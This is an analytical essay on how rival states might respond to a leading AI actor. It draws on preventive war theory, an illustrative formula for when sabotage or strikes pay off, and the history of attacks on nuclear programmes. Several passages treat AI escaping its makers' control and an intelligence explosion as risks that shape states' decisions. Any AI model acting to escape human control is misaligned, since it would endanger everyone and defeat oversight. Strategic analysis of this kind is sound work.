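# How Rival States' View of the Leading AI Actor Affects Whether They Accept It or Act Against It

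## What it means to lead in AI and how rivals can respond

If one actor pulls far ahead in artificial intelligence (AI), other states will have to choose whether to accept its lead or act against it. Their choice may depend on who the leader is. Would states that resist an American, Chinese or corporate leader tolerate a neutral international one?

States may fear any concentration of power outside their control, whoever holds it, in which case a different leader would face much the same resistance. Or they may fear what a particular leader would do with the power, in which case they might resist much less if no single state could steer that leader. Governments faced versions of this problem over atomic energy in 1946 and over American dominance after the Second World War. None has yet faced a runaway leader in AI, so much of the evidence comes from theory, those older cases, and how states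 behave while the lead is still small.

### Leaders, rivals and decisive advantages

The leading AI actor is the state, company or international body that has the most capable AI and the resources to extend its lead. The resources matter because a laboratory can top a ranking for a few weeks without the chips, staff and money to stay there. A rival is a state that competes with the leader for power and could act against its AI project. An outsider is any state that does not control the leading project, whether it is a rival, an ally or neither.

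Strategists worry most about a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could get its way against all others and keep that position. Patell and Guest (2026) use nearly the same definition in *Demonstrating Restraint*, and they call the worst use of such an advantage "trampling", meaning that the holder undermines another country's very survival. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), defines near-total disempowerment for China as either the Communist Party losing power entirely or the country ceasing to be a great power. The first outcome could leave China itself rich and intact, but the party would be deciding how to respond.

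This kind of fear can motivate preventive action, which is sabotage or force used now to stop a rival from becoming more powerful later. Pre-emption is a response to an attack that a state believes is imminent. Israel's 1967 strike on Egyptian forces massing in the Sinai is the textbook case. Its 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osiraq reactor was preventive, since Iraq had no nuclear weapon and was not about to attack. An article in Military Strategy Magazine traces the preventive impulse back to the Peloponnesian War and finds that each case involves shifting power, fear of the future, and forceful warnings of disaster unless the state acts. The bargaining theory of war explains preventive attacks as a commitment problem, in which the rising state cannot make a binding promise not to use its future power.

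An attack on an AI project would nearly always be preventive rather than preemptive, because a model still in training poses no immediate threat. The distinction would be less clear if a government came to believe that the leader's AI was improving itself so quickly that only weeks remained to act.

### Who leads in December 2026

American companies lead in AI. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. No international project competes with them. China's capability is spread over dozens of firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai). The best-known Chinese models are mostly open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter the model.

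Estimates of the gap changed considerably during the year. In April, the US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI (2026) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December. That same month, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a widely watched text ranking and cost 40% less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took this as a sign that the American lead may have collapsed.

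But Kimi K3 did much worse than the strongest models on tests of harder skills. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers reported that it reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. On a test of writing software exploits, it never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

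By the autumn that gap had narrowed too. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits on its own at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, that American model had seemed too dangerous for general release. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, though this compares open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. The gap may widen again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that export controls and a crackdown on copying could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

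The evidence suggests a lead of between four and nine months, shorter in some skills than in others. CAISI's trend lines compare publicly released models, so a laboratory that holds back its strongest system, as happened with Mythos Preview, is further ahead than they show. Part of China's progress also depends on the leader. The House Homeland Security Committee describes Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and train their own models on them. A follower that learns this way can stay close to the leader without being able to overtake it.

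Another question is whether the leader is the United States or three American firms. Patell and Guest point out that the US government can buy strategic capabilities from independent companies, and that rivals may assume the government and these companies have close ties whether or not they do. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American state power.

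### What other states can do

Acceptance means living with the lead without trying to overturn it. A state may accept because it trusts the leader to respect its interests, or because it gains from the leader's technology and protection. It may also acquiesce out of weakness, having no chips, no well-placed spies and no forces that could reach the project. From outside, trust and weakness look alike until the weaker state gets an opening to overturn the lead. Only a state that merely put up with the leader has reason to use it. Some states acquiesce while they wait for their position to improve. Patell and Guest note that a rival that expects to catch up needs to believe in the leader's restraint only until it does.

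Rivals can use espionage to narrow the gap without stopping the leader's project. Both Americans and Chinese contemplate it. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal artificial general intelligence (AGI) if China gets it first. AGI means AI that performs at human level across a wide variety of tasks.

Sabotage aims to slow or stop the project covertly, for example by cyberattack, and one proposed deterrence regime, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rests on the threat of it. Military strikes have the same aim but are open, and would most likely target data centres. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) considers it plausible that either method would halt development at a particular data centre almost at once. Ending a national effort is much harder, and *Superintelligence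 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's whole programme. It also notes that the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. A Chinese lead spread over dozens of firms would be harder still to stop. CNAS nonetheless recommends that Washington use a scenario exercise to rehearse when and how it would intervene against a Chinese AGI effort, so at least some American analysts are considering the option.

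Counter-racing means speeding up one's own AI development because another actor is ahead. Patell and Guest warn that it could make governments reckless in how they build and deploy AI. It is less certain that China is counter-racing than American rhetoric suggests. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not yet the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley.

Finally, a state can refuse to join agreements. It can decline limits on its own AI work, keep inspectors out, or stay away from a body whose rules it thinks the leader wrote. This takes no special capability, so even states that could never mount a strike can do it. It can do real damage when a large state refuses. A wire story carried by ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), reported in September that the US and China each see the other as the problem, though in May their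 leaders had discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

States can mix these responses. In the same year, a government might sign an agreement, spy on the leader and fund a crash programme at home. Its public position would reveal little about which of these it was relying on.

### Fear of misuse and fear of lost control

Rivals resist a leader because they fear that it will use its AI against others, or that it will lose control of its AI, which would then pursue aims that no government chose. Rendall and colleagues distinguish between these fears when they list the dangers of a race: a rival may overtake, the race may start a war, and humanity may lose control of systems far more intelligent than itself. CNAS also treats loss of control as a separate mechanism from new military capabilities.

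The leader's identity directly affects how much rivals fear misuse. Britain and China can expect quite different treatment from the people who command the same American system. But an AI that escapes its makers' control will endanger their allies too. The leader's identity affects this risk only through its competence and caution, so a careless friendly government is more dangerous in this respect than a careful hostile one.

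A state's best response also depends on which danger it fears. A state that fears misuse has good reason to race or to steal the leader's technology, since having a comparable system would restore the balance. For a state that fears loss of control, either response makes the danger worse by adding another rushed project that could go wrong. Sabotage delays both dangers but removes neither. A neutral international leader would ease the fear of misuse to the extent that no state could steer it. It would ease the fear of lost control only if it were also good at keeping AI under control, which neutrality does not guarantee.

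Governments do not give the two fears equal weight in public. In September 2026 Donald Trump said that the United States was leading China in AI and should stay ahead, and he likened AI's critics to "very negative forces" who raise scenarios that will not happen. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, responded by citing experts who said that no winner can escape the risks of AI. That argument is sound but limited, and it also suits China's interests as the country in second place.

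### Whether a decisive advantage is possible

Researchers disagree about whether AI could give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. Those who think it could argue that if each generation of AI helps to build the next one faster, a small lead could grow into a very large one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thinks a lead of only months could be decisive. The leader might then be able to disable an enemy's nuclear forces through cyberattack, find its submarines and mobile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence.

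Sceptics reply that nuclear weapons make a decisive AI advantage very hard to achieve. The political scientist James Fearon, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. Even a first strike that destroyed 95% of a 600-warhead arsenal would leave 30 warheads, enough to ruin the attacker's largest cities. Sam Winter-Levy argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence limits what an AI lead can achieve. He said that contests between nuclear states depend more on which side is willing to run the greater risk than on which is stronger. Nikita Lalwani, the other guest, allowed that a very fast takeoff in AI could change this assessment.

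A separate doubt concerns the size of the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that had only today's systems, but say it might give no such advantage over a country whose AI was slightly behind. On the evidence of 2026, China is slightly behind. The sceptics have the stronger argument if the lead is a few months and grows slowly, but nobody has evidence either way about a lead that compounds.

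Belief in a decisive AI advantage can lead a rival government to act even if no such advantage is possible. Patell and Guest identify three claims an adversary might doubt: that AI can yield such an advantage, that the United States is on course to get it, and that Washington would use it to dominate others. The threat is real only if all three are true, so a government that gave even odds at each step would put the danger at one in eight. A government that feared for its survival might still find that too high. Who leads mainly affects the third judgment, about how the leader would use its advantage.

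Governments can also underestimate AI. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely while that view lasted. A government also can't easily check its guess about a rival's AI. A writer for the Modern War Institute recalls that British and American weather aircraft picked up radioactive samples within weeks of the Soviet Union's secret first atomic bomb test. A training run inside a data centre releases nothing that an aircraft could collect.

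## When attacking a leader early looks worthwhile

A rival that fears a leader's future power still has to judge whether attacking now would leave it better off than waiting. Fighting harms both sides, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should be able to sign a settlement that reflects the likely result instead of fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) identifies two main obstacles to such settlements between rational governments. First, governments have reasons to bluff about their strength and resolve, so each may misjudge the other. Second, even governments that understand each other perfectly may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal. Fearon argues that rational preventive war depends on this second obstacle, called the commitment problem.

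### Why both sides can want a deal and still fight

Suppose, for illustration, that two states share something worth 100 a year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of it and leave the winner with the remaining 80. If the declining state has a 70% chance of winning a war today, fighting now is worth an average of 56 a year to it and 24 to the rising state. Any permanent split that gives the declining state between 56 and 76 a year is therefore better for both than war.

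Next year, however, the odds reverse. The rising state could then expect 56 a year from a war and would accept no less in a settlement, leaving the declining state at most 44. The declining state would get 56 a year by fighting today, so it attacks unless it cares very little about later years. Together, the two states lose 20 a year that a binding promise would have saved.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general condition for when a declining state attacks early. Let d be the share of the prize that war destroys and D the increase in the rising state's chance of winning. A patient declining state fights if D × (1 − d) is greater than d. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, any shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If war would destroy half, the shift would have to be more than 100 points, which is impossible.

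The speed of the shift matters too. If the same 40-point change came at two points a year, no single year's loss would justify a war, and the two states could adjust their bargain as they went. This is why people who study war worry more about forecasts of very fast AI progress than about forecasts of steady progress.

Neither state has to be aggressive for this to happen. Fearon assumes that each government knows the other's motives and that both want to avoid war. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. Iraq was not going to invade the United States in 1990, but control of Gulf oil would have given it leverage over the oil-dependent US economy. German leaders in 1914 feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wished to promise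 restraint, but the promise would have been so clearly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

A government developing superintelligence has the same difficulty. It may sincerely promise to respect other states, but the promise will bind it less as it grows stronger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before any state develops it.

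Fearon's reasoning also implies that a leader's good character can help only so much. Even a moderate government has interests that clash with those of other states, and it will press them harder once it can. The leader's identity makes a difference if those interests clash less to begin with, or if some institution could make the leader keep its promises.

The rising state can also give away part of its new strength. Fearon points to the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory allowed others to make gains of their own. An AI leader could share chips or access to its models. But chips are a source of future power, so sharing them creates another commitment problem. Finland faced a similar problem in 1939, when it refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, largely because it feared Stalin would use them to demand more, and the two countries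 went to war.

Powell also describes a path to war that requires no shift in power. A state may be able to deter its enemy but find that doing so permanently costs more than one attempt to remove the threat. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. If so, he thought, the country might have to consider starting the war at the best available moment. A state that had to match a leader's AI spending indefinitely could come to think the same way.

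### An illustrative calculation

A rough formula can put these considerations together. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A rival acts against the leader if

r × (a × q × L + m × M) > C

Here r is the chance that the action works, and C is the rival's expected loss from acting, including from retaliation. The leader would otherwise gain a decisive strategic advantage with probability a. If it did, it would use that advantage against the rival with probability q, causing the rival a loss of L. The remaining term, m × M, is the expected loss from runaway AI, where m is the chance that the leader loses control of its AI and M is the resulting damage to the rival.

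This example assumes a = 0.5 and L = 100 and leaves out runaway AI for now. Covert sabotage with r = 0.2 and C = 2 is worthwhile once q exceeds 0.2. An open cyber campaign is more likely to work but has a higher cost. With r = 0.4 and C = 10, it is worthwhile once q exceeds 0.5. Missile strikes with r = 0.6 and C = 40 are never worthwhile, because even a rival certain of the leader's hostility would gain 30 at a cost of 40.

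The table shows the value of q above which each action is worthwhile. Each of the last three columns changes one assumption of the base case.

| Action | Base case | Runaway AI added (m × M = 10) | Loss doubled (L = 200) | Advantage unlikely (a = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | never |
| Open cyber campaign | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.25 | never |
| Missile strikes | never | never | 0.67 | never |

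Sabotage has the lowest threshold because it takes few resources. Karl Mueller, a contributor to the Perry World House volume, warns that if an attack takes almost no resources, a tiny chance of success is reason enough to try it. Covert methods also keep C low because the victim may not know whom to punish.

Including the risk of runaway AI lowers the threshold for the open cyber campaign from 0.5 to 0.3. It also makes sabotage break even for a rival that completely trusts the leader's intentions, so a leader with good intentions can still face sabotage if its rivals think it careless.

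The formula overstates the value of attacking in two ways. It assumes that a successful attack removes the danger, but most attacks would only delay it, and a delay of a few months is worth much less. It also leaves out the attack's effect on the leader's attitude. An attack that fails, or succeeds only briefly, gives the leader a reason to use its later advantage against the attacker, which raises q.

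### Where the leader's identity enters

Identity matters most obviously through q, and anything that signals restraint works mainly by lowering this number.

The loss L depends on both the rival and the leader. A defeat that only somewhat reduces a country's influence may still drive its rulers from power. In Powell's model of domestic politics, a faction in power may choose a war that leaves its country poorer if winning would improve its chances of staying in office. The Chinese Communist Party could therefore set L very high if it thought an American leader would try to remove it from power, and lower if the leader were a state with no interest in how China is governed. In the table, doubling L makes missile strikes worthwhile for a rival that puts q above two-thirds.

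The risk of retaliation accounts for much of C. Anyone who bombs an American or Chinese data centre risks war with a nuclear power. A company has only as much protection as its home government is willing to give it. An international laboratory would have no arsenal and would depend on its members to retaliate. If they seemed unlikely to do so, and C for missile strikes fell from 40 to 15, strikes would be worthwhile once q passed 0.5. C might equally rise, since an attack on a shared laboratory would harm all its members at once.

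How an actor organises its work affects r. If China led, its effort would be spread over dozens of firms, so an open cyber campaign might be half as likely to work. At r = 0.2, that campaign would never be worthwhile. A neutral project would probably be more exposed, because to earn trust it would have to admit staff and inspectors from many countries, any of whom could help sabotage it. If this raised r for covert sabotage from 0.2 to 0.4, the threshold would fall from 0.2 to 0.1.

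The leader's competence determines m. Suppose an international project reduced q to 0.1, but disputes among its members made it so badly run that m × M rose to 20. An open cyber campaign against it would then return 10, exactly breaking even. The same campaign against an American leader with q = 0.4 and m × M = 5 would also return 10, so the two projects would be equally worth attacking. Neutrality would lower the risk of attack only if the other terms did not cancel the effect of a lower q.

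The leader's identity has little effect on a, the chance that a leader can get a decisive advantage at all, but a can matter more than all the other terms. At a = 0.1, with no risk of runaway AI, none of the three attacks is worthwhile, however hostile the leader is.

### Whether AI could shift power that far

In his chapter on AGI in the Perry World House volume, Fearon mainly argues that *a* is small when the target has nuclear weapons. To escape nuclear retaliation, a leader would need either a first strike that disarmed its enemy or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at the same moment. It would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate its chances of success. The defender could add to the uncertainty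 by using decoys or choosing its moves at random. If the leader built a near-perfect missile shield, its enemies would turn to other means of delivery, such as Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo or small nuclear devices smuggled into cities in advance.

Fearon also thinks an AI-driven economic boom would not make up for this. North Korea's economy is tiny beside those of the United States, China and South Korea, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon concludes that the prospect of another state reaching AGI first does not justify an intensive arms race or an early attack.

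Fearon also argues that if AGI could do anything physics allows, the only rational policy would be to destroy all such work everywhere, by force if necessary, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers. The leader's identity would hardly matter either in that case or if Fearon is right that AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact. It matters most to a rival that considers a decisive advantage possible but far from certain.

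Fearon's argument is persuasive on invasion and threats to a nuclear state's vital interests, but weaker on slower or less visible losses. He expects AGI to improve propaganda and subversion, though he considers it fanciful that AI could bring most of a population round to one view. Nuclear missiles would do little to reassure a ruling party that feared subversion more than invasion. Countermeasures also take time, and the leader's AI might improve too quickly for rivals to put them in place. The argument does not apply to states without nuclear weapons, though few of them could mount an effective attack.

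Burdette and Demelash (2025) instead assumed that technical progress towards AGI continues and examined how governments would react, in a RAND Corporation working paper titled *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, uses four variables, listed here with their rough equivalents in parentheses: the nature of the expected power shift (a and L), how well preventive action would work (r), what it would cost (C), and whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable (q). The last variable also covers a rival that would never start a war but would make excessive demands once it was stronger, which is the peace that Fearon's declining state fears.

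Burdette and Demelash conclude from three scenarios that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They also find that a preventive war is more likely to be an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The leader may therefore be more dangerous to its closest follower than the follower is to the leader, plausibly because the leader would have better weapons, which raise its r and lower its C. If followers expect this, they raise their estimate of q before anyone has attacked.

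In *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark quotes the report's finding that an attack is most likely when a state's leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the change will be fast and the first mover's lead will last. Slow adoption across the economy and the armed forces reduces the danger, because a follower that thinks it still has time to catch up has less reason to fight. Clark sees a dilemma here for anyone who advises governments. Convincing officials that AI is extremely powerful may lead them to prepare for it, but may also lead them to consider an attack.

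### Acting on uncertain evidence

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most power shifts come from decisions to invest in military strength, whereas the simplest models treat them as something that just happens. If other states can see the decision, the threat of a preventive war deters the investment and peace holds. If they cannot, a state may be tempted to build in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. Its enemies know this and may attack without conclusive evidence that it is building anything.

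AI fits the secret case fairly well, since outsiders can't easily tell what a laboratory has built. The transparent case might not be peaceful either, because peace there depends on a believable threat to attack, and a threat of war against a nuclear-armed leader is hard to believe. A threat of sabotage is more believable, but sabotage may do too little damage for the threat to deter anyone.

When evidence is poor, a rival has to rely on its view of the leader. Suppose it sees only a 20% chance that a hidden project will produce a decisive advantage (a = 0.2). With the other base figures, covert sabotage is worthwhile only if q is above 0.5. The rival would act on a rumour about an enemy's laboratory but ignore the same rumour about a friend's. The leader's identity may therefore matter more in a secretive race than in an open one.

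Better information doesn't always calm a rival. Powell objects to theories that blame war on uncertainty alone, and uses Britain before the Second World War as an example. The British government was unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s and made one concession after another. It became more willing to fight as its doubts disappeared, because it concluded that no settlement it could tolerate would satisfy him. If inspectors found proof that an AI leader meant to dominate others, that proof would likewise remove rivals' uncertainty without reassuring them.

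### Why preventive wars are rare

The historian A. J. P. Taylor judged that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, a view that Fearon cites. Taylor counted only wars, so his claim does not show how often power shifts lead to war. States rise and fall all the time, and *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict*, a doctoral dissertation, points out that large shifts do not always cause wars. The states involved often cooperate as well as compete, and they would lose the benefits of cooperation by attacking.

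Fearon also cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that preventive motives alone rarely cause a war. German leaders in July 1914 accepted a serious risk of war with Russia, but at the start of the crisis they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. Fear of Russia's growth made them more willing to take that risk, but the war probably also needed other causes, such as each side's uncertainty about what the other would do.

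Another reason is that governments can also spy, form alliances or speed up their own programmes, whereas the illustrative formula compares attacking only with doing nothing. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy the results and put them to better use. Under that plan, an attack would damage the research they hoped to steal. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control an AGI built by a private American laboratory, which would lower their estimate of q.

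A close race may also discourage attacks. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a state racing to superintelligence runs a significant risk of great-power war unless its rivals do not grasp the stakes, do not know about the project, or believe they can win. China was only four to nine months behind in 2026, so its leaders may still have believed they could win. If so, American measures that widen the gap, such as export controls, could make an attack more tempting even as they make the American lead more secure.

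Nuclear weapons are probably the strongest restraint between the United States and China. By Powell's formula, a war that destroys half of what the two sides are fighting over is never worth starting, and a full nuclear exchange would destroy far more. But a limited strike on a data centre carries only some risk of such an exchange, and governments have accepted that kind of risk before. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States did so in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a state would be especially likely to do it again if its rival's leading AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which the AI improves itself faster and faster. The state that is behind would then have little time to copy the technology or catch up, and slow adoption would no longer give it a reason to wait.

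## Whether the leader's identity changes how threatening it looks

A rival considering an attack on an AI leader has to guess how likely the leader is to use a decisive advantage against it (q in the illustrative formula). Scholars of international relations disagree about how governments make such guesses and how much the leader's identity affects them.

### Four accounts of threat

The political scientist John Mearsheimer gives the most pessimistic account in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). His theory, offensive realism, starts from five assumptions: there is no authority above states, great powers can all attack one another to some degree, no state can be certain of another's intentions, states want to survive, and they act rationally. He infers that a state is safest when it is as powerful as possible and no other state dominates. On this view, a leading state's good intentions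 do little to reassure its rivals, because they can't verify those intentions and a later government could abandon them. Mearsheimer thinks oceans make it nearly impossible for one state to dominate the whole world, but he makes an exception for a state that could destroy its rivals without fear of nuclear retaliation. A decisive strategic advantage in AI might well put a state in that position.

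Stephen Walt argues in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states oppose whichever power threatens them most, which need not be the strongest. He judges threat by a state's total power, its proximity, its offensive capability and how aggressive its intentions seem. Proximity probably matters less in AI, since a cyberattack crosses an ocean as easily as a border. Offensive capability could matter a lot. A leader that used its best models to find enemy submarines would look more dangerous than one that used them to design drugs, although outsiders would know the second could switch to military uses.

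Alexander Wendt argues that power means little until one knows whose it is. His best-known example, from *Constructing International Politics* (1995), a reply to Mearsheimer, is that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones, because Britain is a friend and North Korea is not. Wendt accepts all five of Mearsheimer's assumptions but denies that they lead to constant fear. He points out that people walk to class without being certain they are safe, because an attack can be possible but very unlikely. States learn what to expect from each other's actions. If one arms, others feel threatened and arm too, but if it reassures them, as Wendt thinks the Soviet Union did in the late 1980s, they may come to trust it.

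The warhead example shows only that identity matters when weapons are dangerous but cannot overturn the balance of power. The United States had thousands of warheads of its own, so neither arsenal could have let its owner dominate it. An AI leader might be able to overturn that balance. Mearsheimer could also reply that Britain and the United States were friends partly because they had a common enemy.

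Mark Haas argues in *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics* (2005) that political leaders judge foreign states largely by ideological distance, meaning how much the two governments' principles for running a country differ. When the distance is large, leaders expect conflict sooner or later, misread each other more often, and fear that the other side's example will encourage their opponents at home. On this view, a one-party state would have more to fear from a democratic AI leader than a democracy would, even if the AI leader treated both the same way. Walt is more sceptical about ideology, because governments in the Middle Eastern alliances he studied cared more about security than about ideological solidarity.

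None of the four was writing about AI, but their theories suggest different reactions to a neutral international leader.

| Theorist | What makes a leader threatening | Likely effect of replacing a national leader with a neutral international one |
|---|---|---|
| Mearsheimer | Power, whoever holds it | Small, since states would fear that a rival might capture the new body |
| Walt | Power, proximity, offensive capability and apparent intentions | Moderate, and larger if the body built no weapons |
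| Wendt | The history of relations between the two sides | Uncertain, since a new body would have no history |
| Haas | Ideological distance between governments | Large for governments that feared the old leader's ideology |

### Which nuclear programmes came under attack

Nuclear programmes offer the closest available test of these theories, because a state building its first bomb gives its enemies a motive for preventive action. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) presents a dataset of every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state that did not yet have the bomb. An attack counts as seriously considered if, for example, a leader authorised one that never took place, asked another country to join in, or argued for it in private.

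Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a state's nuclear programme was more likely to become a target if the state had a history of violent conflict with the potential attacker, had a highly autocratic government, or had foreign policy interests that differed widely from the attacker's. All three factors concern who was building the bomb and how that state got on with the potential attacker. In an earlier version of the paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) express the result in terms of intentions, writing that states were more likely to attack when they believed that the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways.

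The link with past violence is statistically strong. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* found a coefficient of 2.845 for violent conflict, with a standard error of 1.006, according to FORRT's public catalogue of attempts to reproduce research. If past conflict made no difference, chance alone would produce a link this strong about five times in a thousand. A second team got the same figures from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but doesn't show that the pattern would hold in new data. Attacks are also rare, so a history of war can multiply the risk of an attack several times and still leave it small in any given year.

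Individual cases show the same pattern. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* compares Israel's treatment of Iraq and Algeria. Iraq had fought against Israel in 1948 and 1973, and Israel bombed its Osiraq reactor in 1981. Algeria may also have wanted nuclear weapons and was among the last states to consider normal relations with Israel, but the two had never fought a major war, and Israel did not attack Algeria's reactors. A history of war seems to have made an attack much more likely than poor diplomatic relations alone did.

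The evidence on form of government is weaker. Fuhrmann notes that every state attacked before it had the bomb was a non-democracy, although four democracies (Australia, Britain, France and India) also built or considered building one. But three of those four were American allies, which gave the strongest potential attacker another reason to leave them alone. Being a democracy evidently did not reassure hostile neighbours enough to rule out an attack. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona facility in 1967, and Pakistani officials considered attacking Indian nuclear sites in 1984.

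Many of the attacks also took place during wars already under way. Allied forces struck a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and American aircraft hit Iraqi sites in 1991. Targets chosen in wartime are weak evidence of how a government at peace would treat a rising rival.

Surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deterred attacks. Yet Fuhrmann describes cases where such concerns did hold governments back. The United States refrained from bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe. India dropped its plans against Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant partly because officials feared condemnation. The finding may differ from these cases because the dataset counts plans as well as attacks.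 A government may plan an attack but not carry it out because it fears the consequences. Identity may better explain which programmes a government considers attacking than which it attacks.

### The British and Chinese bombs

The United States treated the British and Chinese nuclear programmes very differently. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952 and China in October 1964. Fuhrmann considers it unthinkable that Washington would have attacked British facilities to delay the bomb.

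Britain's friendship with the United States protected it from attack but did not guarantee it access to American nuclear technology. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets even though British scientists had worked on the wartime project. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had shown that it could build nuclear weapons by itself.

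China was an enemy of the United States, a communist one-party state that had fought American troops in Korea and was in dispute with Taiwan, an American ally. In January 1963 President Kennedy's national security adviser told the head of the CIA that Cuba and the Chinese nuclear programme were the two issues foremost in the president's mind. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used newly declassified documents to reconstruct what the administration considered doing about the programme. The National Security Archive (2001), the research institute where both men worked, reported that Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing raids and covert paramilitary operations, and that American officials discussed preventive action with senior Taiwanese officials. Fuhrmann recounts that the options included Taiwanese saboteurs and tactical nuclear weapons.

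Kennedy may also have wanted Soviet help against China's nuclear programme. In 1963 he told his envoy Averell Harriman to raise the programme in Moscow, and historians still disagree about whether he had a joint military strike in mind. If he did, he was willing to work with his main nuclear adversary against a much weaker state that he thought more reckless, which would be hard to explain by power alone.

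The United States did not attack. One reason may have been a State Department study of October 1963, in which officials concluded that a Chinese bomb would change very little. They thought China wanted the weapon partly to deter attacks on its own territory, according to the National Security Archive. *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), an article in The Diplomat, describes their view that the United States could do far more damage to China than China could do in return, even if China had intercontinental missiles. The officials expected the same border wars and support for revolutionaries that Washington already faced, and they recommended no change of policy. Secretary of State Dean Rusk received the study favourably. The article's title overstates the study's role, since the military drawbacks of an attack also weighed against it.

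The officials argued that China's bomb would not shift power very far, not that China was friendlier than Kennedy feared. The United States had considered an attack because of China's identity, but it dropped the idea partly because of the limited shift they expected and the likely drawbacks of attacking.

The Soviet Union's treatment of the same Chinese programme may be even stronger evidence. China sought and received some Soviet scientific and technical help when it began work on the bomb. By 1969 the two countries were fighting on their border, and Soviet leaders seriously considered striking China's nuclear facilities. Power had shifted too, because China's arsenal had grown in the meantime. But the Soviet view of the programme changed as China went from ally to enemy, as Wendt would expect. Mearsheimer could use the same case to argue that today's friendship guarantees little, since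 the alliance had collapsed in little more than a decade.

### Survey experiments on striking democracies

Historical cases differ in too many ways for researchers to isolate the effect of one trait, but survey experiments can change a single detail and keep the rest the same. In the standard example, *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks told roughly 760 British and 1,300 American adults about an unnamed country close to developing nuclear weapons. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not, and all then said whether they would support a military strike on its nuclear facilities.

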